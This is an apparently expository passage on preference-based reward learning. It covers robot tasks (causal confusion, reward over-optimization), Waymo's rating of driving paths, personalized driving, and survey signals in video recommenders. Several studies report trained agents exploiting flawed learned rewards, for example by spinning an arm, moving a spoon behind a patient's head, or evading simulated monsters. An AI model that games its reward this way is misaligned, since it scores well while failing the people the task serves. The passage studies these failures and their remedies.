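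Early in training, a Pong agent misses often and seldom wins a point, so the early clips presumably gave the reward model many more examples of missing than of winning. The learned reward captured the part of the real reward that penalizes misses, and an endless rally avoids that penalty entirely. Once the agent could keep a rally going, it faced situations that the comparisons had never covered.

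Errors in a learned reward do more harm than ordinary prediction errors because training favours behaviour that scores highly. Suppose many possible behaviours are equally good, and the reward model is typically wrong by 1 point on familiar behaviour and by 5 points on unfamiliar behaviour. The highest score will very probably go to an unfamiliar behaviour that the model overrates. A policy trained on this reward therefore drifts towards overrated behaviour, even if the model is just as likely to underrate as to overrate.

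Other learned parts of a training system have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to play Doom entirely inside a neural network's simulation of the game. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. The researchers explained that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it visits states far from the simulator's training data, where the simulator is wrong.

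### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

The usual check on a reward model is to hold back some comparisons and see how many it predicts correctly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that this check can guarantee little. The study used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce attempts of varying quality, then used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. The reward models learned from 52,326 comparisons, and their inputs contained all the information needed to work out the true reward.

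The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the success rates of policies trained on the learned reward and on the true one, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

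The policies failed even though reinforcement learning optimized the learned reward well. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4. Under the true reward the ranking reversed, with averages of −42.7 for the first policy and −5.6 for the second. Reinforcement learning had found behaviour that the reward model scored far above success.

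Tien and colleagues call the underlying problem causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on something that correlates with good behaviour in the training data but doesn't make the behaviour good. In most of the feeding attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores to a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two are the same when the spoon is in front of the face, but a spoon 20 centimetres past the mouth has a signed difference of −20, which the model scores higher than 0. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

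In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below successful ones, but it also rewarded the velocity of one joint, and the arm spun fast enough for that reward to outweigh everything else. In the itch-scratching task, the last section of the arm flailed in a circle near the itch.

A robot's inputs contain many such cues. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, so the joint angles and velocities are distractions. When Tien and colleagues removed them, the policy improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. Removing the distractions raised accuracy on held-out comparisons only slightly, and across their experiments this accuracy was a poor predictor of the policy's quality. Some models with more than 99% accuracy still produced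 bad policies. Irrelevant information is much harder to remove from a camera image than from a short list of numbers such as joint velocities.

The held-out test misses these failures because its comparisons come from the same attempts as the training data. If every spoon in the training set comes from the front, so does almost every spoon in the test set. The peeling robot's reward model also ordered more than 90% of held-out pairs correctly, no better than the models that failed here. But that robot trained only on recorded strokes, so its policy had much less opportunity to find the model's errors.

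### Better-chosen comparisons and stated reasons

One response is to choose comparisons that separate the real cause from the misleading cue. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti tested this in grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In some tasks, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recordings show the agent going straight to the goal and stopping there, still water predicts success, and the reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

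Their method picks the recording whose place in the ranking would be most informative for the model, then asks for enough comparisons to place it in a complete ranking of everything chosen so far. On a task with a lava barrier, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of comparisons, mainly because fewer of the five training runs learned the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and two earlier ways of choosing informative pairs were often indistinguishable from the standard method. Any selection method is also limited by the recordings available. If none shows the agent stopping away from the goal, comparing them cannot reveal that still water is irrelevant.

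In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask the rater for a reason as well as a choice. If the rater chooses a large red box over a small blue one in every comparison, the choices could equally reflect a preference for red or for size. The reason "because the box is larger" identifies size as the basis for the choice.

The difficulty is to make the reward model use the reason. In their method, called ReCouPLe, a trainable network turns a clip into a vector φ (a list of numbers), and a pretrained language model turns the task description into a vector θ. The clip's score is the inner product φ·θ, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The language model also turns the reason into a vector ψ, which divides φ into two parts:

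part aligned with the reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

remainder = φ − part aligned with the reason

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the score of the aligned part, so the stated reason has to account for the rater's choice. A second loss pushes the scores of the two remainders to be equal. If size lay along one axis and colour along another, a reason about size would train the model to explain the choice by size and not by colour. A looser version lets the remainders' scores differ as long as the aligned parts' scores differ more.

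Hwang and colleagues tested reward models on a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The test swapped the colours. The table shows how often image-based reward models still ranked the correct clip higher after the swap. The ReCouPLe results are for its stricter version.

| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
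|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one task at a time | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Comparisons, four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Reasons added as a separate prediction target | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| ReCouPLe | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The model that scored 5% on the pulling task after the swap had predicted every comparison correctly before it. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was choosing almost entirely by colour. Much of the improvement came from training on tasks with opposite colours, which weakens the link between colour and success. When the reward models received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images, training on the four tasks together averaged 86% without reasons, and ReCouPLe averaged 88%. Reasons therefore help most when the misleading cue is prominent and little in the other data contradicts it.

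Policies trained offline on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often. Hwang and colleagues report up to twice the baselines' performance on a task for which the reward model had seen no comparisons. The reward model ranked only 66% of pairs correctly on that task, compared with 55% without reasons. Raters may not need to explain every choice. Accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 78% with numerical inputs and reasons for a quarter of the pairs, compared with 82% when every pair had a reason and 54% for a model trained on that task's comparisons alone.

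A program, not a person, labelled the pairs and wrote the reasons from the known reward, and all the robots were simulated. In the cube tasks, these reasons were always correct. People may name the wrong cause, or mention one consideration when several affected their choice, and Hwang and colleagues list noisy or costly reasons among the limits of their work. Asking for reasons also can't correct a misled rater. Someone fooled by the feigned grasp would explain that the robot is holding the object, which would reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

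### Fresh labels, ensembles and demonstrations

Collecting new comparisons during training is the natural fix for the endless rallies and the spinning arm. Once raters see the arm spin, they will prefer almost anything else, and the reward model will learn to score spinning low. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy learns, and Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting it interactively. However, raters can object only after the robot has misbehaved. This is harmless in a simulator but serious when the robot is holding a spoon near a patient's face. New comparisons also cannot prepare the reward model for a change that hasn't happened yet, such as the first day the larger cube is blue.

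An ensemble of reward models might warn that a learned reward is unreliable without a human having to check it. The networks' predictions should agree where data are plentiful and may differ where data are scarce, so a designer could lower the reward where they differ. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement only to choose questions. They also tried a single network, but drew no conclusion about what the ensemble contributed. Disagreement may not reveal causal confusion. If the cubes' colour and size always go together in the data, all the networks may learn to rely on colour, perhaps because it is easier to detect, and they will then agree on the wrong cube when the two no longer match.

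Keeping the policy close to demonstrations limits how far it can exploit errors in the learned reward. Demonstrated feeding never puts the spoon behind the head, so a policy that stays close to it won't either. This may even protect against misled raters, because a person operating the robot actually closes the gripper around the object, and a feigned grasp is a different movement. The evidence is indirect, since the peeling robot and RECAP both improved while training on recorded behaviour, but neither experiment was designed to test this protection. Staying close to demonstrations also prevents the policy from discovering a much better way of doing the task. And it doesn't help with the swapped cubes, where an ordinary grasping movement picks up the wrong object.

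### The missing curve

Tien and colleagues' results resemble over-optimization in language models because the learned reward ends high while the true reward ends low. However, their main results cover only the end of training, so they do not show whether true success rose first, as it does in the curve Gao and colleagues measured, or how far the policy could have moved before true success began to fall. Hwang and colleagues cite Gao's work and warn of the same effect, but they report ranking accuracy and final success rather than the curve.

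Measuring it would require the policy's true success rate at many points during training, and how far its behaviour is from the behaviour in the comparisons. A simulator can supply both. On a real robot, testing ten saved versions of a policy 20 times each would take 200 attempts, and if the policy succeeds half the time, each success rate would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A robot policy trained from scratch has no sensible starting behaviour, so it is better to measure distance from the recorded attempts.

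More comparisons helped in Gao's experiments, but Tien and colleagues had more than 50,000 and still got a robot that almost never scratched the itch. Another 50,000 comparisons of spoons approaching from the front would add very little information about spoons behind the head, while a few that show a spoon there might be enough. For robots, the number of comparisons is therefore a poor measure of how hard one can safely optimize, unless the comparisons cover the behaviour that the policy is likely to reach.

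## Ranking driving decisions and personal style

When raters compare two robot clips, both attempts have happened, but a car takes only one path through a scene, so nobody knows how a cyclist ahead would have reacted to another. A recommender's click logs have a similar gap. More than one path may also be acceptable, since a driver can wait behind a stopped bus or pull out around it. Yet imitation training treats the recorded path as the right answer, and the usual test of a driving model measures how far its path is from the recorded one. Preference feedback could correct this if people can judge a path that no car has driven.

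### How Waymo's raters score a path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waymo collected such judgments. The dataset has 4,021 scenes of situations that are rare in daily driving. Waymo used hand-written rules and a multimodal language model to search its driving logs for these scenes and sort them into 11 categories, such as roadworks, debris and cars cutting in. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search kept 0.1%, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that.

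Raters first watch the whole scene and pick the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the problem is visible and the car has begun to respond. A motion model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three paths, at least one of them good, and scores them.

A viewing tool shows the rater the camera images, the map, the other road users and the candidate paths. The rater can step forward in time to see where each path would put the car, but the other road users move as they did in the recording. If a candidate path cuts in front of a van, the van does not brake, and the rater has to imagine whether its driver would have. Unlike a driver, the rater also knows what happened next.

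Each path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a safety problem, a breach of traffic law or a late reaction, and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters may deduct more when several faults coincide. They score each path against this rubric rather than comparing it with other paths. The rubric is lenient about near misses. A path with a near miss and no other fault loses only 2 points and scores 8, although the researchers treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

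The rater feedback score extends these ratings to new paths. It checks a path's position after three and five seconds against each of the three rated paths. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, a path keeps the full rating if, after three seconds, it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise of the rated path. After five seconds the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values. Beyond the limits, the score falls steeply:

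score = rating × 0.1^(e − 1)

where e is the sideways error divided by its limit or the lengthwise error divided by its limit, whichever is larger. The calculation takes the best score among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second approaches a cyclist on the right, and the recorded driver went straight on. One rated path runs 2 metres to the left of the recording at both times and scores 10. Another runs 2 metres to the right, which is unsafe and illegal, and scores 6. The third brakes hard and finishes far behind. If one model predicts the left path and another predicts the right, a distance measure ranks them equally because both are 2 metres from the recording, while the rater feedback score gives them 10 and 6.

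The same scene also shows a weakness in the scoring. A path 3.5 metres to the left of the recording is 1.5 metres from the best-rated path. It scores 3.2 (10 × 0.1^0.5) after three seconds and 10 after five seconds, for an average of 6.6. That is barely higher than the score for passing too close to the cyclist, even if the extra room does no harm. A path unlike any of the three rated paths scores 4, however good it is.

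Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the rater feedback score and closeness to the recording. WayNet had one of the smallest distance errors but scored lower than most models, while HMVLM scored near the top despite being further from the recordings than many. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that the recorded paths themselves average only 8.13 on the validation scenes. Some of the missing points may reflect imperfect driving, and others may arise because the recorded path lies outside the limits around all three rated paths. The logs also mix manual and autonomous driving, so not every recording is a human benchmark.

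Waymo's researchers checked the new score by showing that it rises from 7.14 to 7.39 as a model gains advantages that should help, such as more cameras. Having raters score the models' own paths would be a stronger check.

### Training a motion model on preferences

The rater feedback score can also serve as a reward. Rowe and colleagues first trained a vision-language model to imitate recorded driving, then used reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated scenes. For each scene, the model produced eight paths, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. This raised the model's score on Waymo's test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99, the best in Waymo's 2025 challenge. Most of that score came from the imitation training, and the test used the same measure as the reward.

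*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) replaced the raters with a vision-language model that picks the best of 12 paths, so each choice gives 11 pairs for training with DPO. Unlike Waymo's raters, this model is given only the present and the past. The rater feedback score rose by 11.94% over the pretrained model, and the distance from the recording fell by 10.01%. Both results come from replay, where the driving model proposes a path for a recorded scene but the path doesn't affect what happens next.

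*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (Tian and Goel, 2025) obtains preferences from recorded human driving without new labels. Its traffic simulation model, developed at Waymo, takes one second of a recorded scene and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

For each training scene, the model generated 64 possible futures. The researchers ranked them by similarity to what really happened, then paired the 16 most similar with the 16 least similar. To measure similarity, they described each road user at each moment by five features: collision, distance to the road's edge, clearance from others, control effort and speed. Collisions carried ten times the weight of speed. A method called optimal transport then matched moments in the simulated future to moments in the recording so that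 the total difference between them was as small as possible. Because it can match moments at different times, a car that brakes just as gently but a second later counts as nearly the same.

They trained the model on these pairs with the loss from *Contrastive Preference Learning*, measuring each probability relative to the starting model, as DPO does. The table compares the result with other ways of using the same recordings. Realism measures how probable the recorded future is, as estimated from 32 simulated futures. The last column gives the distance between the recording and the closest simulated future.

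| Training | Realism | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Pairs ranked by the five features | 0.739 | 1.413 |
| Pairs ranked by distance from the recording | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| Recording preferred to every simulated future | 0.720 | 1.539 |
| Imitation of the futures ranked best on the features | 0.723 | 1.428 |

Ranking by distance brought the model closer to the recordings but made its traffic less realistic. Ranking by features raised realism from 0.721 to 0.739 but moved the model further from the recordings. The choice of features matters, because ranking by comfort alone lowered realism to 0.705. Part of the gain from feature ranking arises because the realism measure uses the same features as the ranking. The gain shows that the traffic looks more like human traffic, which a simulator needs, but a passenger may not want to be driven that way.

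Tian and Goel also plotted how realism changed as the model drifted from its starting point, which the robot studies did not do. With one comparison for every two training scenes, drift made the model worse. With more comparisons, the same amount of drift improved it, although drifting further eventually lowered realism again. This resembles the over-optimization Gao and colleagues measured in language models, with a simulator's realism measure in place of true quality. Other road users respond in this test, but only as the model predicts they would. None of these three methods was used to drive a car on the road.

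### Whose style?

Waymo's rubric applies one standard to everyone, whereas *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to fit the individual. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, rather than comparing clips. The researchers trained one network to encode the questionnaires and another to encode the driving, so that the two codes for the same person would be similar. They then trained a vision-language-action model with a reward for acting as that person had acted. Of the two codes, the model receives only the questionnaire's, so it can also drive for someone whose driving it has never seen.

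The team trained the policy on 25 of the drivers and kept five for testing. Ten evaluators rated how closely its driving resembled each person's own, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8.3 for two drivers from the training group and 7.8 and 8.0 for two new ones. An earlier method, which adjusts only a preference for speed or comfort, scored between 3.5 and 6.2. These ratings measure resemblance, which may differ from preference. Someone who brakes late may still want a car that brakes early, and the study did not ask its drivers how they would like to be driven.

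The policy also takes spoken-style instructions such as "I'm late for work". GPT-5 translated each instruction and scene into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts reviewed them. The instructions changed the driving in simulation, where a route ended at the first collision.

| Instruction | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Average speed | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
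| Aggressive | 79.5 | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 27 s |
| Neutral | 82.0 | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 41 s |
| Conservative | 82.7 | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 47 s |

Five evaluators then rated clips for how well they followed the instruction, how smooth and efficient they were, and how safe they seemed. In all four kinds of scene, two evaluators gave their highest marks to the conservative drives, two to the aggressive ones and one to the neutral ones. Averaging the scores hides these preferences. For emergency braking, the three styles averaged 8.4, 8.5 and 8.4, although individual evaluators' marks for them differed by as much as 1.2 points. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings would learn to score the three styles almost equally.

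Passengers can give feedback during a trip by taking the wheel or speaking. This captures changes of mind that a questionnaire would miss, and it doesn't require them to compare two versions of the same junction. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines physical corrections with speech because a correction alone is ambiguous. Steering away from traffic cones also changes the car's lane position and its distance from a puddle, so a system that relies only on steering adjusts its estimate of how much the person cares about all three. If the person also says to stay away from the cones, a language model identifies the cones as the relevant feature, and the system mainly updates its estimate for that feature. In driving and manipulation simulators, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with simpler methods.

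### Personal preferences for household robots

In *Drive My Way*, it is hard to separate a quicker trip from a riskier one. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark for household robots in which a preference changes how the robot does a task but not the goal. It covers 37 preferences, such as picking up a mug by its handle, keeping away from the stove or choosing red objects. The researchers wrote these preferences themselves and included them in the robot's instructions, so the benchmark tests whether a policy can follow a stated preference, not whether it can discover one. Fifteen survey participants rated only how plausible the preferences were (8.35 out of 10) and how human the demonstrations looked (9.11).

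The benchmark contains 312 tasks and gives each attempt a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts only if the robot completes the task. Without special training, a vision-language-action model called π0.5 completed 97.5% of attempts with a preference about movement, but its satisfaction score was 24.4%. Earning ¼ on every success would give that score, so the model apparently did the task in its usual way. Its reported score over all preferences was 37.9%, which is puzzling because it scored no higher than 25% in any of the three preference categories.

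Training on demonstrations of the preferences raised satisfaction to 82.5%, but it was only 28.4% when the same tasks and preferences appeared in new room layouts. Learning preferences could also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. The original model completed 97.6% of tasks that came with no preference. A version trained first on ordinary tasks and then on preferences completed 52.3%, and one trained on a mixture completed 91.0%. With the mixture, however, satisfaction with movement preferences fell from 85.4% to 66.1%.

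When a preference contradicted the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. The benchmark's scoring prioritizes the task, but the policy had not learned to do so.

### Why taste cannot set the safety limits

A passenger's experience is a poor guide to risk. Following the car ahead too closely feels fine on almost every trip because that car seldom brakes hard, so passengers could honestly favour close following for months. The danger also falls on pedestrians and other drivers, who don't choose the passenger's settings.

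The reward in *Drive My Way* shows how a preference can override safety:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to collision stays above a limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose two paths are equally comfortable, but the cautious one stays above the limit with an efficiency of 0.5, and the risky one falls below it with an efficiency of 1.0. If safety and efficiency each have a weight of 0.35, the cautious path scores 0.525 on those two terms and the risky one scores 0.35. If an impatient passenger's instruction changes the weights to 0.2 for safety and 0.6 for efficiency, the cautious path scores 0.5 and the risky one scores 0.6.

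Wang and colleagues also allowed a shorter time to collision when the instruction was aggressive. They capped the settings for each style and had experts check them, but the aggressive policy still completed fewer routes. On emergency-braking routes, the aggressive instruction lowered the driving score for one person's profile from 95.1 to 84.0, while three other profiles lost less than 2 points each. The same instruction can therefore be riskier for some people's profiles than for others.

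The remedy is to take the safety limit out of the sum. The car would reject every path that breaks this fixed limit, then choose among the rest according to the passenger's taste. Someone in a hurry could still have brisker acceleration on a clear road. Engineers and regulators would set the limit from evidence about crashes. A separate check would enforce it, because the conflict results in *LIBERO-PeRM* give little reason to trust a policy to rank competing instructions correctly. That benchmark excludes unsafe preferences, so it doesn't test whether a robot would refuse one.

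Expert ratings need the same protection. Because the rater feedback score never falls below 4, a policy trained on it gets no higher score for replacing a disastrous path with one that is only bad.

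## What users' behaviour and survey answers tell a recommender

Waymo's raters scored driving paths against a written rubric. A recommender instead learns from its own users, who open the app to watch or buy something, not to grade recommendations. It learns mostly from what they do (play, skip, like, share) and, far less often, from their survey answers.

Every view produces some behavioural data, but users rarely answer survey questions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows a questionnaire with about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. The film site MovieLens put questions about films on its homepage 3.0 million times in 2023 and 2024, and members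 ignored 98.8% of them.

The few answers users give can still be useful. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared MovieLens members' guesses of how they would rate films they had not seen with the ratings they later gave. Across 551 guesses, the correlation with the later ratings was 0.69, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.59 for the best model the researchers trained. MovieLens was weakest at choosing among its own top candidates. For pairs of films from the hundred it ranked highest for a member, its predictions gave the right order 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while members' guesses gave the right order 70% of the time.

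Those 551 guesses are a small part of the 26,020 that members made, and they cover only films that somebody then chose to watch and rate. On old films with many ratings, the trained models did as well as the members or better. Asking members therefore seems to help most when there is little behavioural data.

### What a click or a finished video can mean

On a short-video platform, a "click" often means only that somebody watched for longer than a set time. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons a user might reach that threshold without liking the video, including a misleading title or thumbnail, an accidental touch and the video's position on the screen. In a week of data from one short-video platform, 29% of about 62,000 questionnaire answers were negative. This shows that recommended videos can often disappoint, although most views have no answer, so 29% isn't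 the rate for all views.

Likes are more deliberate, but people can see how many others have liked a video, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some simply copy them. The absence of a like means little, because most people who enjoy a video don't press anything. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) write in *USM*, an account of surveys at TikTok, that negative signals are scarce because platforms tend to make the buttons for negative feedback harder to find.

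Watch time is available for every view, but the platform has to decide how to count it. One common measure of interest in short videos is the watch ratio, which *FlexRec* (2026) defines as watch time divided by the video's length. Somebody who watches all of a 10-second clip has a ratio of 1.0, while somebody who watches four minutes of a 10-minute lecture has a ratio of only 0.4, despite watching for 24 times as long. Counting minutes instead favours long videos. Both measures give the same score to a viewer who enjoyed the video and one who watched just as long waiting for a promised ending that never came.

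Likes and watch time can also favour different videos. *CLEAR* (2026) compares recommended Instagram Reels that matched a viewer's declared interests with those that didn't, among people who had declared at least one interest. Viewers liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. But they skipped the matching videos within three seconds more often, by 1.6 percentage points, and spent less time on them. A system that ranks by likes would therefore show more matching videos than one that ranks by watch time. The two groups of videos may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused either difference.

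### Scores for single items

InstructGPT's raters compared answers, but a like, a watch time or a survey answer concerns one item, and its value depends partly on the person who gave it. Chen and colleagues describe a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + match between member and film + noise of the occasion

A generous member might give 4.0 stars to a film she barely enjoyed, while a strict member gives 3.5 stars to his favourite. Pooling their ratings would make the first film seem better. If each member compared two films instead, generosity would cancel out, because it adds the same amount to both films' ratings.

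*Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that song ratings depended more on who was rating than on the song. It predicted a user's rating of a song from the user's average rating of other songs and other users' average rating of that song. An increase of one standard deviation in the user's average went with an increase of 0.279 in the new rating, compared with 0.114 for the same increase in other users' average.

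A platform can pair two survey answers from the same user and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to them, which removes the effect of how generously that user rates. The pair is still not as good as a direct comparison, because the user may have watched one video in bed and the other on a crowded train, and the noise from both occasions affects the result.

### Who sees, who chooses and who answers

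Position bias arises because people notice and click prominent items more, whatever their quality. An item at the top of a page gets clicks it would not have received further down, and a model trained on those clicks will put it at the top again.

Selection bias arises because the items with feedback are not a random sample. The platform chooses what to show, and users choose what to watch and rate, usually things they expect to like. Marlin and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, asked users to rate randomly chosen items and found that these ratings differed from ratings of items the users had picked themselves.

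Nonresponse bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it. Suppose a platform shows a survey to 10,000 viewers, half of them frequent users and half occasional ones:

| Viewers | Surveys shown | Liked the video | Response rate | Answers | "Like" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 5,000 | 80% | 4% | 200 | 160 |
| Occasional | 5,000 | 40% | 1% | 50 | 20 |

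Of all the viewers, 60% liked the video, but 180 of the 250 survey answers, or 72%, were positive. The survey figure is too high because frequent users gave 200 of the answers and liked the video more often than occasional users did. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving each answer a weight of 1 divided by the probability that such a person responds. An answer from a frequent user counts 1/0.04 = 25 times and one from an occasional user 1/0.01 = 100 times. The weighted share is (160 × 25 + 20 × 100) / (200 × 25 + 50 × 100), which is 60%.

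Platforms have to estimate the response rates. TikTok trains a separate model to predict who will answer, and one of its most important inputs is the number of surveys a person has submitted before. When the estimated probability is very low, one answer with a weight of 10,000 could outweigh hundreds of others, so Zhang and colleagues set a minimum for the estimate. Without the weighting, their recommender ranked the video that the user clicked next in first place 35.2% of the time instead of 36.4%. The loss is small, and the test measures clicks, not the satisfaction that the surveys were supposed to capture.

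Weighting also can't correct for differences that the platform doesn't record. Suppose half of a group of users with identical recorded data liked a video, and 2% of those who liked it answer the survey, compared with 1% of the others. Two-thirds of the answers will be positive. Because the users' recorded data are identical, every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 67%. Only a follow-up with some of the people who didn't answer could reveal the error.

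### Facebook Reels' interest survey

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses surveys to recommend short videos on Facebook Reels. It asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta receives thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and nonresponse. It then groups the five possible answers into two classes to simplify the model and reduce noise.

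Thousands of survey answers a day are too few to train a large network to predict what each user thinks of each video. Meta therefore uses them to train a small model on top of the main ranker, which has already learned from behaviour to predict reactions such as likes and watch time. The small model takes those predictions as inputs, along with some new information about the user and the video, and estimates the probability that the user would be satisfied. It could learn, for example, that a long predicted watch time is weaker evidence of satisfaction when the predicted chance of a like is low. This lets a few answers affect the ranking of videos that nobody has been asked about.

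Meta adds the predicted interest score to the final ranking formula, which gives a modest boost to videos with high scores and demotes those with low scores. The company also uses the score earlier, in candidate retrieval, to find more videos that fit a user's interests.

The survey answers showed that Meta's earlier rule for identifying interests had worked poorly. In the table, precision is the share of the method's matched videos that users confirmed as matches, and recall is the share of confirmed matches that the method identified.

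| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the earlier rule would identify about 370 as matches and be right about 178 of them. The survey model would identify about 410 and be right about 260. Labelling every video "not a match" would be correct 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule. The survey model is clearly better than that, although more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches are not.

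Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, and the main measure of success is based partly on the survey that the model learned from. The answers in the test were new, so the result shows that the model can find videos that score well on the question, but not that the question measures what people want from an evening of videos. The rise in engagement isn't an independent check either, since Meta introduced the survey because engagement was an unreliable guide to interest.

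TikTok's results come closer to a separate check. Its survey model predicts which videos users will say they dislike or find inappropriate, and the ranker uses those predictions. After launch, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and use of the dislike button by 2.57%. Users report and dislike videos without being surveyed, so these drops suggest that the survey picked up complaints that don't depend on how its questions were worded.

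### Training the ranker on questionnaires

Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets them answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Li and colleagues distinguish this question from one about interests, which is more about a person's lasting tastes. A football fan might say that a blurry clip of a match fits her interests very well but still be dissatisfied with it.

Li and colleagues show the questionnaire only after a user has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the people who answer have seen enough to judge. This excludes everyone who left sooner, many of whom presumably disliked what they saw, and the ranker has only their skips to learn from.

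Meta trains its survey model separately and adds the score to the ranking. Kuaishou's method, EASQ, instead continuously updates the main ranker as answers arrive. Because behavioural data from thousands of views would outweigh each answer, EASQ gives the questionnaires their own small set of weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a large network. Questionnaire answers train these matrices and a separate satisfaction network, and the behavioural data can't overwrite what either has learned.

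The satisfaction network learns from pairs in which one video received a better survey answer than the other, using the same loss that fits a reward model to human comparisons. An additional loss, adapted from DPO, then trains the main ranker to prefer the better video in each pair. EASQ uses the satisfaction network as the reference in this loss, whereas DPO uses the fixed starting model. As a result, the more clearly the satisfaction network separates two videos, the harder the loss pushes the main ranker to separate them.

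Pairs of answers from one person are scarce. At Kuaishou's rates, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer less than once every 50 days on average. Most pairs must therefore come from the few users who answer often, and their tastes may not be typical.

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two settings within the app. The table shows the changes relative to the existing ranker.

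| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The changes in survey answers are much smaller than Meta's, but the questions and the existing systems differ, so the two tests don't show which method is better. Li and colleagues' one-week test can't establish their conclusion that EASQ produces lasting value for users instead of short-term engagement, especially since watch time also rose.

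They also offer evidence that the questionnaire is valid. Users who chose "satisfied" engaged with that video more than they usually do, and those who chose "dissatisfied" engaged less. Some agreement is reassuring, because answers unrelated to behaviour would be suspicious. But if the agreement were perfect, the platform could rely on behaviour alone and wouldn't need the questionnaire.

### A question chosen because it predicts return

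A platform that can ask only one question has to decide which. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, compared three on a large social media platform, with between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries:

- a question about how likely the user was to come back to the platform for more posts of the same kind
- "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which is also the question on Facebook Reels
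- "Was this video worth your time?"

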